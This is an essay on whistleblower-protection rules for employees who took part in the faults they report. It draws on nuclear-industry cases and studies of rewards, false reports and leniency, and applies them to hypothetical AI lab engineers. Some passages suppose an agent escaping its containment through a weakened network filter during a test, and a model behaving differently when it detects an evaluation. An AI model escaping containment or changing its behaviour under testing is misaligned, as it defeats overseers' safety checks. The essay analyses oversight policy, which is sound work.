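The U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2012) summarizes a case in which two workers, Dean and Lamb, claimed that a Houston power company had dismissed them for raising concerns about security at its nuclear plant. About a year after Dean's dismissal, the company discovered that he apparently had a restricted security document. The judge found both men entitled to relief and recommended that Lamb get his job back with full back pay. Dean was to receive back pay only up to the date of the discovery and would not get his job back.

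A reporter can also behave badly after the dismissal. In *Willy v. The Coastal Corp.*, the employee gave misleading testimony about his earnings since losing his job, and the judge recommended that he receive nothing. The Secretary of Labor rejected this in 1994 because it would have let a company that had broken the law escape all liability because of a lie told years later. The Secretary noted that prosecutors or the bar's disciplinary committee could deal with the dishonesty.

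The Secretary also distinguished lost pay from reinstatement, because forcing a company to take back a deceitful employee serves little purpose. Drafters can use the same distinction. People's discomfort with protecting C is mostly about C returning to safety work, and a rule can prevent that while still making the company pay C's lost wages if it retaliates.

### What the exclusions have done in practice

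Some decisions under the deliberate-violation exclusion involve the kind of conduct it seems written for. In *McKinney v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1992), the employer showed that a worker had disabled two airtight doors in a reactor's containment, exposing the employer to a $75,000 penalty. The worker never answered the employer's motion, so the judge accepted the employer's evidence and dismissed the claim.

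*Hibler v. Exelon* is the closest case to Engineer C's. Hibler falsely certified weld inspections. His employer had pressed him hard to carry out the inspections, but nothing showed that it had told him to falsify the records. He lost his protection, and the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, upheld that result in 2006. According to the department, the Board agreed that there was no need to decide whether the company had retaliated against him, so the case left that question unanswered.

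In *Dotson v. Anderson Heating and Cooling* (1995), a refrigeration worker had cheated with his colleagues on a certification exam while their boss was in the room. He argued that denying him protection would discourage other wrongdoers from coming forward after a change of heart. The judge saw some merit in this but answered that the clause excluding wrongdoers from protection could only apply to such people. That is nearly right, because an employee who breaks a rule and stays quiet has no report to protect. It is also a good reason to doubt the clause, since it can only take protection from people who spoke up.

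The most troubling result involves people who broke a rule to prove that a danger existed. In the U.S. Department of Labor Administrative Review Board's *Fields v. Florida Power Corporation* (1998), three reactor operators at the Crystal River plant in Florida believed that the company's limit for hydrogen pressure in a storage tank was too high. They told the engineering department and a manager, who assured them it was safe. A colleague raised the issue with the government inspector at the plant, who suggested a formal complaint. In September 1994 a manager showed one of the operators a draft memorandum that would have closed the matter.

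Two days later they ran their own test during a night shift, without permission, while the reactor was at full power. They pushed the tank to its limit and kept going for 43 minutes after an alarm came on. The data was inconclusive, so they repeated the test the next night with a colleague standing by in protective clothing in case of an accident. The second test showed that they had been right, and the company learned that its limit was wrong. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that the plant had routinely operated outside its safe design limits.

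The company eventually dismissed two of the three and moved the third out of operations. The Board held that the nuclear statute did not protect them. It rejected the employer's argument that "deliberately" covers every act that isn't an accident, because innocent employees would lose protection. But it held that the exclusion also covers employees who act with "reckless disregard" of whether a violation will result, even if they don't know that one will. The operators did not know the test was a violation. The Board found them reckless because they understood the danger and could have gone to senior managers or the NRC's regional office.

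In *Fields v. United States Department of Labor Administrative Review Board* (1999), the operators' further appeal, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the result "regardless of their motives, good or bad". This is consistent, because if bad motives don't disqualify a whistleblower from protection, good motives can hardly restore protection lost for another reason. The tests were dangerous, and the operators had concealed the first one for almost eleven months, so they might well also have lost an ordinary inquiry into why the company dismissed them. But the exclusion made that inquiry unnecessary, and they would have lost even if the company had really fired them for their earlier complaints.

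An AI engineer could easily end up in a similar position. Suppose Engineer A reports the hole in the containment and a manager replies that it is only theoretical. A then lets an agent use the hole to reach a real outside address and sends a screenshot to the regulator. If the law forbids exposing outside systems to an untested agent, A has caused a violation without direction from the employer, and loses protection because of the same test that made the report convincing.

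The requirement that the employee acted "without direction" matters most to Engineer B. Andrew Siemaszko worked at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where the reactor head was badly damaged. According to the NRC (2009), a jury found him guilty of lying to the agency, and he received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. The NRC fined his employer $5.45 million over the damage. A judge dismissed Siemaszko's retaliation claim because of the convictions.

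In 2012 the Board sent Siemaszko's claim back for a hearing. His convictions proved that he had deliberately caused a violation, but not that he had acted on his own. A jury had convicted his supervisor of the same fraud. The company had asked Siemaszko to help draft the replies to the NRC, and his superiors had reviewed and edited them. At the time, the company badly wanted to avoid a shutdown. The Board held that an employer's direction can be implied, and asked whether the employer was involved enough to have directed or pressured him. A supervisor's mere presence, as in *Dotson*, does not meet that test.

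B's manager gave an actual instruction, which should be enough, but may not be if the manager was acting against company policy. In *Fields*, two of the three operators had been following the third, their shift supervisor. The Board did not accept this as direction from the employer, because the supervisor had no authority for the test. A company could argue that B's manager also acted without its authority.

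One member of the Board, writing separately in Siemaszko's case, pointed out that on a strict reading of the clause, a minor breach of a procedural regulation removes protection as completely as serious misconduct does. The member proposed treating deliberate misconduct as *McKennon* treats after-acquired evidence, so that it could reduce the remedy but would not defeat the claim. This departs from the plain words of the statute, under which the protection "shall not apply", but a legislature writing a new statute would not be bound by that wording.

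### Three engineers under five rules

Suppose the company dismisses A, B and C because of their reports, and only later learns of C's falsified results. The two statutory exclusions apply only to someone who broke a legal rule, so the table assumes that the law requires accurate containment tests and applies the antitrust wording to that requirement.

| Rule | Engineer A | Engineer B | Engineer C | Where it misfires |
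|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | Full remedy | Full remedy | Full remedy | C returns to safety work |
| Reduced remedy, as in *McKennon* | Full remedy | Full remedy, unless the company would have dismissed B for the sign-off alone | Pay until the company discovers the falsification, and normally no job | The company gains by searching the reporter's files after the dismissal |
| Planner-and-initiator rule | Full remedy | Full remedy | Nothing | An eager follower keeps protection, while anyone who acts alone counts as a planner |
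| Deliberate-violation exclusion | Full remedy | Full remedy if the instruction counts as the employer's direction | Nothing | It excludes people who break a rule to prove a danger, and lets the company punish C for the report |
| General unclean-hands defence | Uncertain | Probably nothing | Nothing | It excludes many of the best-informed witnesses, and nobody can predict how far it reaches |

The planner-and-initiator rule suits antitrust better than engineering, though it looks the most moderate of the three exclusions. Price-fixing always has several participants, so it makes sense to separate the organiser from the rest, but many engineering faults are the work of one person. An engineer who skips a required check has, in a sense, planned and initiated the breach, so the rule would treat them like the head of a cartel. Yet if a colleague had devised the false results and C had gladly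 typed them in, C would keep full protection for conduct that is hardly better than devising them.

A more basic problem with any exclusion, wherever the line falls, is that the company needs it only when it cannot prove that it would have dismissed C even without the report. If the company dismissed C because of the falsification, it can win without an exclusion by proving that. But if, for example, the company knew about the falsified results for a year, was content with them, and fired C only after C told the regulator, the exclusion protects an employer that tolerated the fraud and punished its disclosure.

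Sometimes the company has an honest reason but weak proof. The U.S. Code requires a nuclear employer to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same step anyway, but the employer can establish the exclusion on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, so the exclusion is an easier route to the same result. Congress added the stricter standard to the nuclear statute in 1992, fourteen years after the exclusion. If that standard seems too hard on employers, a legislature can openly lower it for every case without making protection depend on the employee's role.

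### Whether taking part creates a duty to report

So far the argument has been about which rule produces better results. The philosopher Michael Davis offered a moral theory in which the reporter's role counts in favour of disclosure. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he criticised a common view, associated with Richard De George, that the duty to blow the whistle comes from being able to prevent serious harm.

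Davis thought this view treated whistleblowers as passers-by who happen to see someone in danger. Most real whistleblowers are insiders whose own work is involved. The idea of preventing harm also did not fit the famous case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the Challenger space shuttle's booster rockets. He opposed the launch in 1986 and later gave evidence about it to a presidential commission, but by then the astronauts had already died.

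On Davis's complicity theory, a person must disclose what they know when these conditions hold:

- the information comes from their work for an organisation that they belong to voluntarily;
- they believe the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- they believe that their work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak;
- these beliefs are justified and true.

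Suppose the company knows the containment doesn't work and intends to keep running its agents. Engineers A and B help to maintain the system, so their silence would make them part of the wrong. Under the theory, they therefore have a duty to speak, while an accountant who overhears the problem at lunch does not. A broad clean-hands rule would protect the accountant but exclude B. It seems unjust for the law to deny people protection for doing what morality requires of them.

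Davis's theory is less helpful to Engineer C than to Engineer B, because it concerns wrongdoing by the organisation and C falsified the results secretly. Until the company learns of it, the wrong is mostly C's own. C surely ought to confess, but that duty comes from the ordinary obligation to undo harm one has caused. The theory therefore provides a good argument against a rule that excludes B, but has little bearing on a rule that excludes only C.

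Critics have questioned whether complicity is the right foundation. David Kline's *On Complicity Theory* (2006) argues that Davis's problem cases rest on misreadings of the older view. It also argues that complicity theory cannot explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers, given how much a report can harm a company and its employees. Society protects them because it wants to know about dangers, not to keep engineers' consciences clear.

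Kline seems right about the purpose of legal protection. The accountant deserves protection as much as B does, although Davis's theory places no duty on the accountant. But the public's interest in hearing about a danger doesn't depend on what the reporter did, so it doesn't support a clean-hands rule either. A duty to speak also doesn't by itself create a right to keep one's job. A thief has a duty to return stolen goods, but doesn't usually get to keep their job for doing so. Davis gives a reason not to deter participants from reporting, but he doesn't show that every participant should get everything a bystander would.

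### Fairness to colleagues who refused

Suppose that before B signed the incomplete test, the manager had asked another engineer, who refused and then missed a promotion. B signed, kept the manager's favour and later reported the problem. It seems unfair for the law to treat the two alike, and even more unfair if C was the one who gave in.

Part of the answer is that job protection only lets B keep the position B already had, and takes nothing from the colleague. The injustice is the colleague's missed promotion, which the law can address directly. The U.S. Code, for example, protects nuclear workers who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice, if they tell the employer what is unlawful about it. Withdrawing B's protection would not compensate the colleague, who might also need B as a witness to what the manager asked for.

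This answer is weaker if the reporter gained from the wrongdoing. C might have received a bonus for finishing the tests early, or a promotion that would otherwise have gone to someone more careful. A company can recover the bonus and reverse the promotion if it would do the same to anyone who had faked results without reporting it. It is harder to ask the colleague to work beside C again and rely on C's measurements. That is a good reason to refuse reinstatement, but the company should still pay the wages it owes for an unlawful dismissal.

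### The person who makes a fault in order to report it

Employers may also worry that the rule invites sabotage. An engineer who expects to be laid off could quietly delete a line from the network filter, wait a week, report the hole, and claim that any dismissal is retaliation. The Senate committee that proposed the nuclear exclusion in 1978 had a similar concern. In its report, the committee gave the clause's purpose as "to avoid abuse of the protection", according to the U.S. Department of Labor Administrative Review Board.

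An engineer who did this would be taking a considerable risk. The report directs investigators to the filter, where the company's software normally records who changed each line and when. If they trace the deletion to the engineer, the company has an excellent reason for dismissal unrelated to the report, and the engineer may have committed a crime. If they can't trace it, the company cannot prove a deliberate violation, so an exclusion would not help it. The exclusion adds to the deterrent only when the company can show that sabotage is more likely than not but cannot meet a stricter standard.

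Those middle cases may be more common in AI than in a power station. A disabled door is hard to explain innocently, but a badly labelled batch of training data looks much the same whether someone planted it or mislabelled it because they were tired. Under a rule without an exclusion, a company might then have to keep an engineer it strongly suspects, at least until it has better evidence, which is a real burden. It can move the engineer away from sensitive systems in the meantime, if it does the same with other suspected saboteurs.

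An exclusion also frightens people who have done nothing of the kind. An engineer who made an honest mistake in the filter can see that the evidence will look like sabotage, and may decide to fix it and tell nobody. People who reasoned that way would never have told the NRC's resident inspector about the tank at Crystal River. How many people an exclusion deters is an empirical question, and experiments on excluding ringleaders are relevant to it. But a saboteur who hopes never to be caught has the least reason to care about the exclusion.

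One practical advantage of an exclusion is that it can end a bad case early, as it did in *McKinney*, without a long hearing about the employer's reasons. But the employer still has to prove the sabotage. In *Hadden v. Georgia Power*, a 1990 nuclear case summarised by the U.S. Department of Labor, the judge refused to let a bare accusation stop the proceedings, because otherwise any employer could escape review by making one.

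On balance, a reduced remedy handles these worries better than a bar. If the company proves that the reporter knowingly created the danger, without direction or pressure, the reporter should normally not get the job back, and back pay should stop on the date the company found out. The company would still be liable for retaliating. It would have some incentive to search the reporter's files for misconduct, a concern the Supreme Court acknowledged in *McKennon*. A statute can limit that incentive by reducing the remedy only for misconduct that the company has dismissed others for.

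### What "taking part" means when the product is an AI model

It is much harder to say who took part in the failure of an AI system than in an accident caused by someone disabling an airlock door.

Suppose one team trains an agent by rewarding it for finishing tasks despite obstacles. Months later, another team shortens the network filter's list of blocked addresses because the filter was slowing down legitimate work. During a test, the agent meets an error, tries other routes, and gets out through an address that is no longer on the list. A less persistent agent would have stopped at the error, and the old filter would have blocked the address. Both teams contributed, as did whoever wrote the test and whoever approved it, though none of them did anything unusual.

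A deliberate-violation exclusion does not apply to most of these people, because it requires that the employee *caused* a violation and did so deliberately. Earlier decisions applied this requirement. In one, a laboratory worker's sloppy tests did not trigger the exclusion because nobody showed that they had caused a violation. A company policy that excludes anyone who "contributed to" or was "involved in" the problem has no such limit, and a manager could decide afterwards which of these engineers to exclude.

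Timing also makes knowledge difficult to judge. Suppose an engineer chooses training data in March, and an evaluation in August shows that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The engineer could not have known this in March, and so did not knowingly cause it. But by August the engineer may have spent months improving the model, and may keep doing so for several weeks while trying to persuade a manager to act. A rule should make clear that continuing ordinary work after finding a problem, while raising it internally, is not participation in the problem. Otherwise, the longer an engineer spends trying to resolve the problem internally before reporting it elsewhere, the less protection they have.

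The recklessness test from *Fields* is particularly unsuited to AI. The Board relied on the operators' awareness of the danger and on the inherent danger of nuclear power. Many people who build advanced AI have said publicly that it may be extremely dangerous, including the current and former employees who signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn. A company's lawyers could quote these statements to argue that an engineer knew the risks and trained the model anyway. The engineers most open about the danger would then be the easiest to call reckless. If a legislature wants any reduction for participants in AI cases, it should require actual knowledge that the act would create the danger or deceive the people checking for it.

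Often the reporter has not caused any legal violation. If no law requires accurate containment tests, neither statutory exclusion would apply to C. This matters little under a statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking, because C's report might not be protected anyway. But a statute that also protects warnings of serious danger would cover the report, and an exclusion copied from nuclear law would not apply to the falsification.

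A drafter might try to close that gap by treating the company's own safety procedures as legal requirements. C would then lose protection, but so would an engineer who filed a test report two days late. The separate opinion in Siemaszko's case identified the same problem with minor breaches. The employer, who writes the procedures, would also have a say in who loses protection. A rule that denies protection to anyone who knowingly falsified safety results or knowingly disabled a safeguard would apply to C whether or not a law was broken. A would stay protected, and so would B if the rule keeps the exception for people who acted under direction or pressure.

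## What experiments and field data show about who reports

The argument for ignoring motive depends on the prediction that generous protection will not lead to many false accusations, and the argument against clean-hands rules depends on the prediction that such rules deter people with useful information from reporting. Economists have tested parts of both predictions using laboratory experiments, surveys and court records.

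Court records document people who risked their careers, but they include only cases that somebody reported, so they don't show how much wrongdoing stayed hidden or how many employees kept quiet. In a laboratory, the experimenter can observe every offence and every lie, but the participants are usually students playing for a few euros. Surveys cover ordinary employees, but record only what they say they would do.

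### Whether protection brings false reports

Critics of whistleblower protection worry that weak performers who expect to lose their jobs will file reports so that they can't be fired. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) studied this concern through several versions of a laboratory game with 648 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg.

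In each of 30 rounds, participants played in groups of four, as an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who could only suffer harm. The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, which harmed the third party. The employee knew whether the employer had broken the rule and chose whether to send a report. The prosecutor saw only the report, and could pay for an investigation that always revealed the truth. A guilty employer then paid a fine of 60. At the end of the round the employer could dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40. About half the employees were less productive than an outside replacement, so the employer had a business reason to dismiss them.

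The main comparison involved 240 of the participants. Half played without protection, and the rest played under a rule that stopped the employer from dismissing anyone who had sent a report, true or false. The table gives the share of employees who reported.

| Employee | Did the employer break the rule? | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive | Yes | 76% | 97% |
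| Less productive | No | 23% | 81% |
| More productive | Yes | 64% | 89% |
| More productive | No | 14% | 38% |

Protection increased true reports in both groups, but it increased false reports more. About four in five of the less productive employees with an innocent employer made an accusation.

That result is weaker evidence against generous protection than it first appears. These employees knew what the employer had done, so every false report was a deliberate lie, which a reasonable-belief rule would not protect. The game had no penalty for lying and treated every report as reasonable. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where accusers may struggle to find another job and lose their coworkers' respect. Their figures therefore show roughly what happens when lying goes unpunished and nobody can detect it in time.

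In another version, employees gained protection only if the investigation found wrongdoing. Under that rule, 19% of less productive employees and 5% of more productive ones accused an innocent employer, compared with 72% and 27% in an otherwise identical version where any investigation brought protection. True reports were almost equally common in both versions.

Mechtenberg and colleagues warn against concluding from the result that the law should protect only reporters who turn out to be right, because real courts can take years to establish the truth and the reporter has no protection in the meantime. Also, nobody in the game could be honestly wrong, as an engineer who reasonably misreads a log would be. A rule that required proof would leave such an engineer unprotected, and the experiment cannot show how many people in that position would stay quiet.

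### What a motive test would have removed

Like Engineer D, who reports just after a bad performance review, the less productive employees had something to gain from reporting whether or not the report was true. The experiment did not include a motive test, but its figures give a rough idea of the effect one would have had.

Given the rates at which employers broke the rule and employees reported under the protection rule, 100 less productive employees would send about 38 true reports and 49 false ones, and 100 more productive employees would send about 50 true and 17 false. Excluding the less productive employees, who could report to protect their jobs, would remove most of the false reports but also more than two-fifths of the true ones. Penalizing only people who knew their reports were false would leave all 88 true reports in place.

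Employers who complain about self-interested reports also sometimes concede that the reports are valid. Mechtenberg and colleagues quote a practitioner who was troubled by employees who raised issues to protect themselves after marginal performance, but who admitted that some of these issues had merit.

### What the prosecutors did with the reports

Protection did not improve detection in the main comparison. Employers who broke the rule escaped detection in 29% of cases without protection and 38% with it. They also did not break the rule less often when employees were protected. This was mostly because prosecutors investigated 93% of reports when employees had no protection but only 65% when they had it.

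Protection had brought in reports, but prosecutors left many of them uninvestigated. If they had kept investigating 93% of reports, the share of wrongdoing that went undetected would have fallen to roughly 13%, assuming employers and employees behaved as before.

Prosecutors had some reason to investigate less often when employees were protected. The points in the game made an investigation worthwhile only if at least two in three reports were true. Without protection, 71% were true, but with it only 58% were, so a prosecutor who cared only about points should have stopped investigating once employees had protection. False reports don't fully explain the prosecutors' behavior, however, because in the version that protected only reporters who were proved right, 76% of reports were true and prosecutors still investigated only 79% of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors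 may underestimate how informative reports are whenever protection exists.

The two-in-three threshold depends on how much the prosecutor loses by investigating a false report. If that loss had been 10 points instead of 20, investigating would have been worthwhile whenever more than half the reports were true, as they were under protection. For AI, this makes the technical capacity of the body receiving reports as important as the wording of the protection rule. A regulator whose engineers can rerun a containment test in an afternoon can check many mistaken or malicious reports, but one that has to hire a consultant for three months will start guessing which reporters to believe.

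Considering why people report might help a regulator decide how to respond. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, asked how readily a regulator should act on tips under different theories of what motivates whistleblowers, such as a wish to clear their conscience, concern for society or a grievance against their employer. They found that the best response depends on which theory is right, and that routinely pursuing every complaint is not in general the best policy, even when pursuit costs nothing.

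Another argument against reacting mechanically to reports comes from a 2019 model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, which Mechtenberg and colleagues summarise. If an authority investigates whenever someone reports, and only then, the employer can infer from an investigation that someone has reported. The reporter is harder to identify if the authority sometimes investigates without a report and sometimes doesn't investigate a report immediately. Otherwise, on a small team, the first inspection after a quiet year would nearly identify the reporter.

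The experimenters also ran a version of the game in which employers had no business reason to dismiss anyone, because the outside replacement was no better than a less productive employee. In this version, protection roughly doubled the reporting of real wrongdoing, and employers with less productive staff broke the rule in 32% of rounds instead of 50%. Prosecutors again became less responsive to reports, by as much as before. Protection therefore seems to deter wrongdoing in some settings, but less than it would if prosecutors followed up on reports.

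### False reports when money is on offer

Rewards tempt people to lie more than job protection does, so schemes that pay for information are a useful test. The main one in the United States is the False Claims Act, under which a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 of these lawsuits, filed from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals court decisions increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain, but only in the districts under each court, so the researchers compared changes in those districts with changes elsewhere over the same period.

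Lawsuits rose by 6.9% in the affected districts, and the extra ones do not seem to have been mostly worthless. The Justice Department should have dropped worthless cases quickly, but its investigations became 36.5% longer on average. The percentage of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the percentage that settled rose by 3%. Confusing allegations could also lengthen investigations, but it is hard to see why they would settle more often. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had told their employer first, although critics of rewards had also predicted one.

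A fraud lawsuit takes far more effort than reporting in the Hamburg game, which took a single click. The whistleblower needs evidence and normally a lawyer, and a weak case can take years. The result from these lawsuits therefore doesn't show that an easy complaint form would attract equally serious reports. But it does show that people who want money often make useful reports, which is contrary to the assumption behind a rule that disqualifies them for wanting it.

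Theory helps explain why generous reward schemes don't necessarily attract many false reports. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021), in *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud*, modelled rewards together with mistakes by courts, the standard of proof and penalties for fraudulent reports. They concluded that a scheme works only if these are in balance, with larger rewards matched by heavier penalties for lying. According to their 2017 working paper, a scheme can fail if courts demand too much proof, because nobody reports and the company breaks the law. It can also fail if courts accept too little, because employees then accuse the company whether or not it is guilty, so the company gains nothing by obeying the law and breaks it anyway.

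In the model, making courts more accurate was the only improvement with no drawback other than cost. The policy also fails where courts are often wrong or where the law hardly punishes false reports. The whistleblower's motive is not one of these variables. The model assumes that employees respond to money and is used to find penalties and standards of proof under which selfish people tell the truth. According to a VoxEU column on this research, American evidence suggests that false reports have not been a major problem.

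Official statistics on failed complaints are a poor guide to how often whistleblowers lie. OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 retaliation cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, according to Mechtenberg and colleagues. But OSHA was deciding whether an employer had unlawfully punished someone. It might dismiss a case because the employee complained too late, or because the employer had another reason for firing them, even if the original safety warning was true.

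### What moves people to report

Some people report at their own expense. In the version of the Hamburg game without a business reason for dismissal, a less productive employee who reported had a 77% chance of losing their job, compared with 18% for one who stayed silent. Reporting reduced their pay by about 24 points on average, out of a wage of 40. Even so, 48% of these employees reported when the employer had broken the rule, while only 6% accused an innocent employer. Conscience therefore appears to be a real motive for reporting.

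The sacrifice was small, since fifteen points were worth one euro and the experimenters paid out on only three of the 30 rounds. The design may also have encouraged sympathy, because people who played employees in some rounds played the harmed third party in others. AI engineers may feel similar sympathy, since a dangerous failure could affect them too, but they have much more to lose by speaking up.

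Whistleblowers face considerable career risks, although estimates vary widely. In more than a third of the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues examined, employees said they had been fired. They reported harassment in about 16% of cases, threats in about 10% and demotion in about 6%. Only 21% of cases involved no reported retaliation. These employees were suing their employers, so their accounts may overstate the retaliation. Their disputes may also have been unusually bitter, because employees have less reason to sue if the company fixes the problem they reported.

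Dey and colleagues used public records to compare whistleblowers' later lives with those of coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar positions. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. The study estimated each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood, which would miss a pay cut that didn't cause the person to move. It found no meaningful difference in divorces, legal records or traffic violations.

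The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years, ignoring interest. But this is an average, and an employee with a mortgage who is deciding whether to report may care more about the chance of receiving nothing, or about having no salary while the case is running.

Outcomes were worse in an earlier, widely cited study of fraud at large American companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that 82% of employee whistleblowers were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Dey and colleagues point out that this figure covers only 17 people. The two studies are compatible, because someone can be fired and find a comparable job a year later. Of 89 whistleblowers whose online profiles Dey and colleagues examined, 52% moved to a job that was as good or better, although 35% changed industry.

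Changing industry would be especially hard for a containment specialist, whose skills have limited use outside AI. A rule that restores lost wages may not make up for the end of a specialised career.

### Whether money spoils good motives

Dyck, Morse and Zingales also produced the best-known evidence in favour of rewards. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports their finding that employees exposed 41% of frauds where the False Claims Act could apply and 14% where it could not. Money may not explain the whole gap, because the Act covers companies that sell to the government, such as hospitals and defence contractors, and their staff may also find fraud easier to recognise or document. Dey and colleagues better isolate the effect of money by following the same districts before and after rewards increased. They found a much smaller effect on the number of lawsuits.

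Critics of rewards argue that paying people for a moral act can make them less willing to do it, an effect economists call motivational crowding-out. For example, an engineer who would gladly warn a regulator for nothing may not want colleagues to say it was for the money. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, looked for this effect in survey experiments with a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. They compared rewards with legal protection, a duty to report and liability for staying silent. In some cases, offering money led to less reporting.

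That finding should make drafters careful, but it concerns what people said they would do. Respondents lose no money by refusing a hypothetical reward, and many people like to think they would speak up for free. Feldman and Lobel themselves report what they call a "holier-than-thou effect".

Butler and colleagues tested how money and reputation together affect whistleblowing in a laboratory experiment. Participants formed firms of three, and six other people played the public. A manager could break the law, which benefited everyone in the firm and harmed the public. An employee could report the manager, who was then always penalized. Reporting cost the employee money in some versions and brought a net gain in others. In some versions, members of the public could also send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The experimenters varied whether the public knew how much the manager's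 conduct had cost them.

This design bears more directly on the question of role than the Hamburg game does, because the potential whistleblower benefited from the wrongdoing. Rewards still increased reporting, according to Mechtenberg and colleagues, who cite a similar result from Schmolke and Utikal. So a reward can persuade an employee to expose an offence they gained from. But the employees in this game had not committed the offence. They resemble an engineer who received a bonus because a model was released early, so the result is much weaker evidence about Engineer C.

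McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which reporting first rises with the size of the reward and then falls, because managers who fear that an employee could become rich by reporting a defect stop telling employees about defects. Managers at an AI company could respond by restricting access to evaluation results, which would leave fewer people able to notice a problem. The model concerns rewards, and job protection alone gives employees much less reason to hunt for defects to report.

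### Whether participants come forward when treated leniently

The best evidence on people who took part in an offence comes from price-fixing cartels. Many competition authorities run leniency programmes, which spare a member who reports the cartel from punishment or reduce it. Experimenters reproduce this by letting subjects set prices in a simulated market, agree to keep them high and then decide whether to report the agreement.

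Butler and colleagues summarise experiments on rewards for reporting cartels. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) had participants compete only once, and found that rewards made them more likely to report their cartel but did not bring prices down. In Bigoni and co-authors (2012), the same sellers met repeatedly, as real competitors do, and the first to report received a reward. Participants reported at high rates, which strongly discouraged them from forming cartels.

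Giancarlo Spagnolo, who co-wrote several of these studies, predicted this effect in a theoretical paper in 2004. Suppose three companies fix prices, and each knows that the first to confess will escape punishment and be paid out of the others' fines. Each then has to worry that another will confess first, which makes the agreement less stable even if nobody ever confesses.

In a bribery experiment also summarised by Butler and colleagues, Abbink and Wu simulated companies that paid officials for illegal favours. Amnesty and rewards strongly deterred bribes when people dealt with each other only once, but had a limited effect when they dealt with each other repeatedly. Other experiments found similar results with amnesty alone. Colleagues on an engineering team deal with each other every day, so the result for repeated dealings is probably more relevant to them.

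How a team formed may also affect whether its members report misconduct. Reuben and Stephenson studied groups whose members could cheat and could report one another. According to Mechtenberg and colleagues, people reported misbehaviour less often when members had chosen their groups than when the experimenters had assigned them. Many AI safety teams consist of people who chose to work together, sometimes following a colleague from one company to another. In such a team, leniency may have to overcome loyalty as well as fear.

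Barring cartel ringleaders from leniency may deter people from organising cartels, because they could not escape punishment by confessing. But it also weakens the distrust that makes leniency work, because the other members have less reason to fear that the ringleader will confess. In a cartel of three with one ringleader, each ordinary member normally has two potential confessors to worry about. If the law bars the ringleader from leniency, the ringleader has little to gain by confessing, and each ordinary member has only one to worry about. The effect is greater with two companies, because the follower no longer has to hurry to confess first.

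So an exclusion can hold a cartel together even though it looks severe toward the person who started it. This argument does not apply to an engineer who acted alone and had no partner to distrust. For that engineer, an exclusion matters mainly because it affects whether they report at all.

### What an exclusion costs an engineer it does not reach

A worked example shows how this decision can change. All its inputs are assumed, and none comes from data.

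Suppose an engineer would give up $40,000 to see the hole in the containment fixed, and there is a 40% chance that the company retaliates if the engineer reports it. Retaliation costs the engineer $200,000 in lost pay and shares without legal protection, but only $40,000 with it, because a tribunal restores the other $160,000.

Under a rule with no exclusion, the expected cost of reporting is 40% of $40,000, or $16,000. The engineer expects a net gain of $24,000 and reports.

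Now add a clause that excludes people who caused the fault, and let *q* be the chance, as the engineer sees it, that a tribunal will apply the clause. The expected cost becomes

0.4 × [*q* × $200,000 + (1 − *q*) × $40,000] = $16,000 + $64,000 × *q*.

The engineer stays silent once this exceeds $40,000, which happens when *q* is above 37.5%. The result does not depend on whether the clause would really have applied, so an engineer who thinks there is an even chance of exclusion stays silent even if every tribunal would have ruled in their favour.

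The next table applies this to Engineer A, who did ordinary work, Engineer B, who followed an instruction, and Engineer C, who falsified results unasked. The last row assumes that engineers place different values on a fix, spread evenly between nothing and $100,000.

| | No exclusion | A, with exclusion | B, with exclusion | C, with exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of being excluded | 0% | 10% | 50% | 95% |
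| Expected cost of reporting | $16,000 | $22,400 | $48,000 | $76,800 |
| Net gain if a fix is worth $40,000 | $24,000 | $17,600 | −$8,000 | −$36,800 |
| Share of such engineers who report | 84% | 78% | 52% | 23% |

The clause is meant for C, but it also stops many people in B's position and a few in A's from reporting. Most AI engineers resemble A or B more than C, so even a modest effect on them could prevent more reports than the large effect on people like C.

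The exclusion could also make retaliation more likely, because a manager who thinks it might defeat the engineer's claim has less to fear from firing them. If this raises the chance of retaliation from 40% to 60%, an engineer who values a fix at $40,000 stays silent when the chance of exclusion is only one in six. People also tend to dislike large, uncertain losses more than the expected value of those losses would justify.

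Reducing the remedy deters reporting less than denying it does. Suppose a tribunal restores half the loss, instead of none, when it finds the reporter at fault. B's expected cost falls from $48,000 to $28,000, so B reports. C's falls to $38,800, which is just low enough for C to report too.

These results depend on the example's inputs. If engineers cared enough about a danger to give up $100,000, even C would report under the full exclusion. If they were certain how the clause applied, A and B would behave as though it did not exist. That certainty is hard to provide in AI because it is difficult to determine who caused a failure. The example also leaves out the reporter's legal liability for the fault, which might frighten C far more than losing a job. Nor does it count any falsification that the exclusion prevents.

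### How far fraud and cartel findings carry over to AI

The general finding that protection makes people more willing to report probably applies to AI engineers, who have at least as much to fear from dismissal as anyone else. But the estimates of how large the effect is come from German students and from frauds against the American government, so a drafter should not assume that protecting AI staff would raise reporting by any particular percentage.

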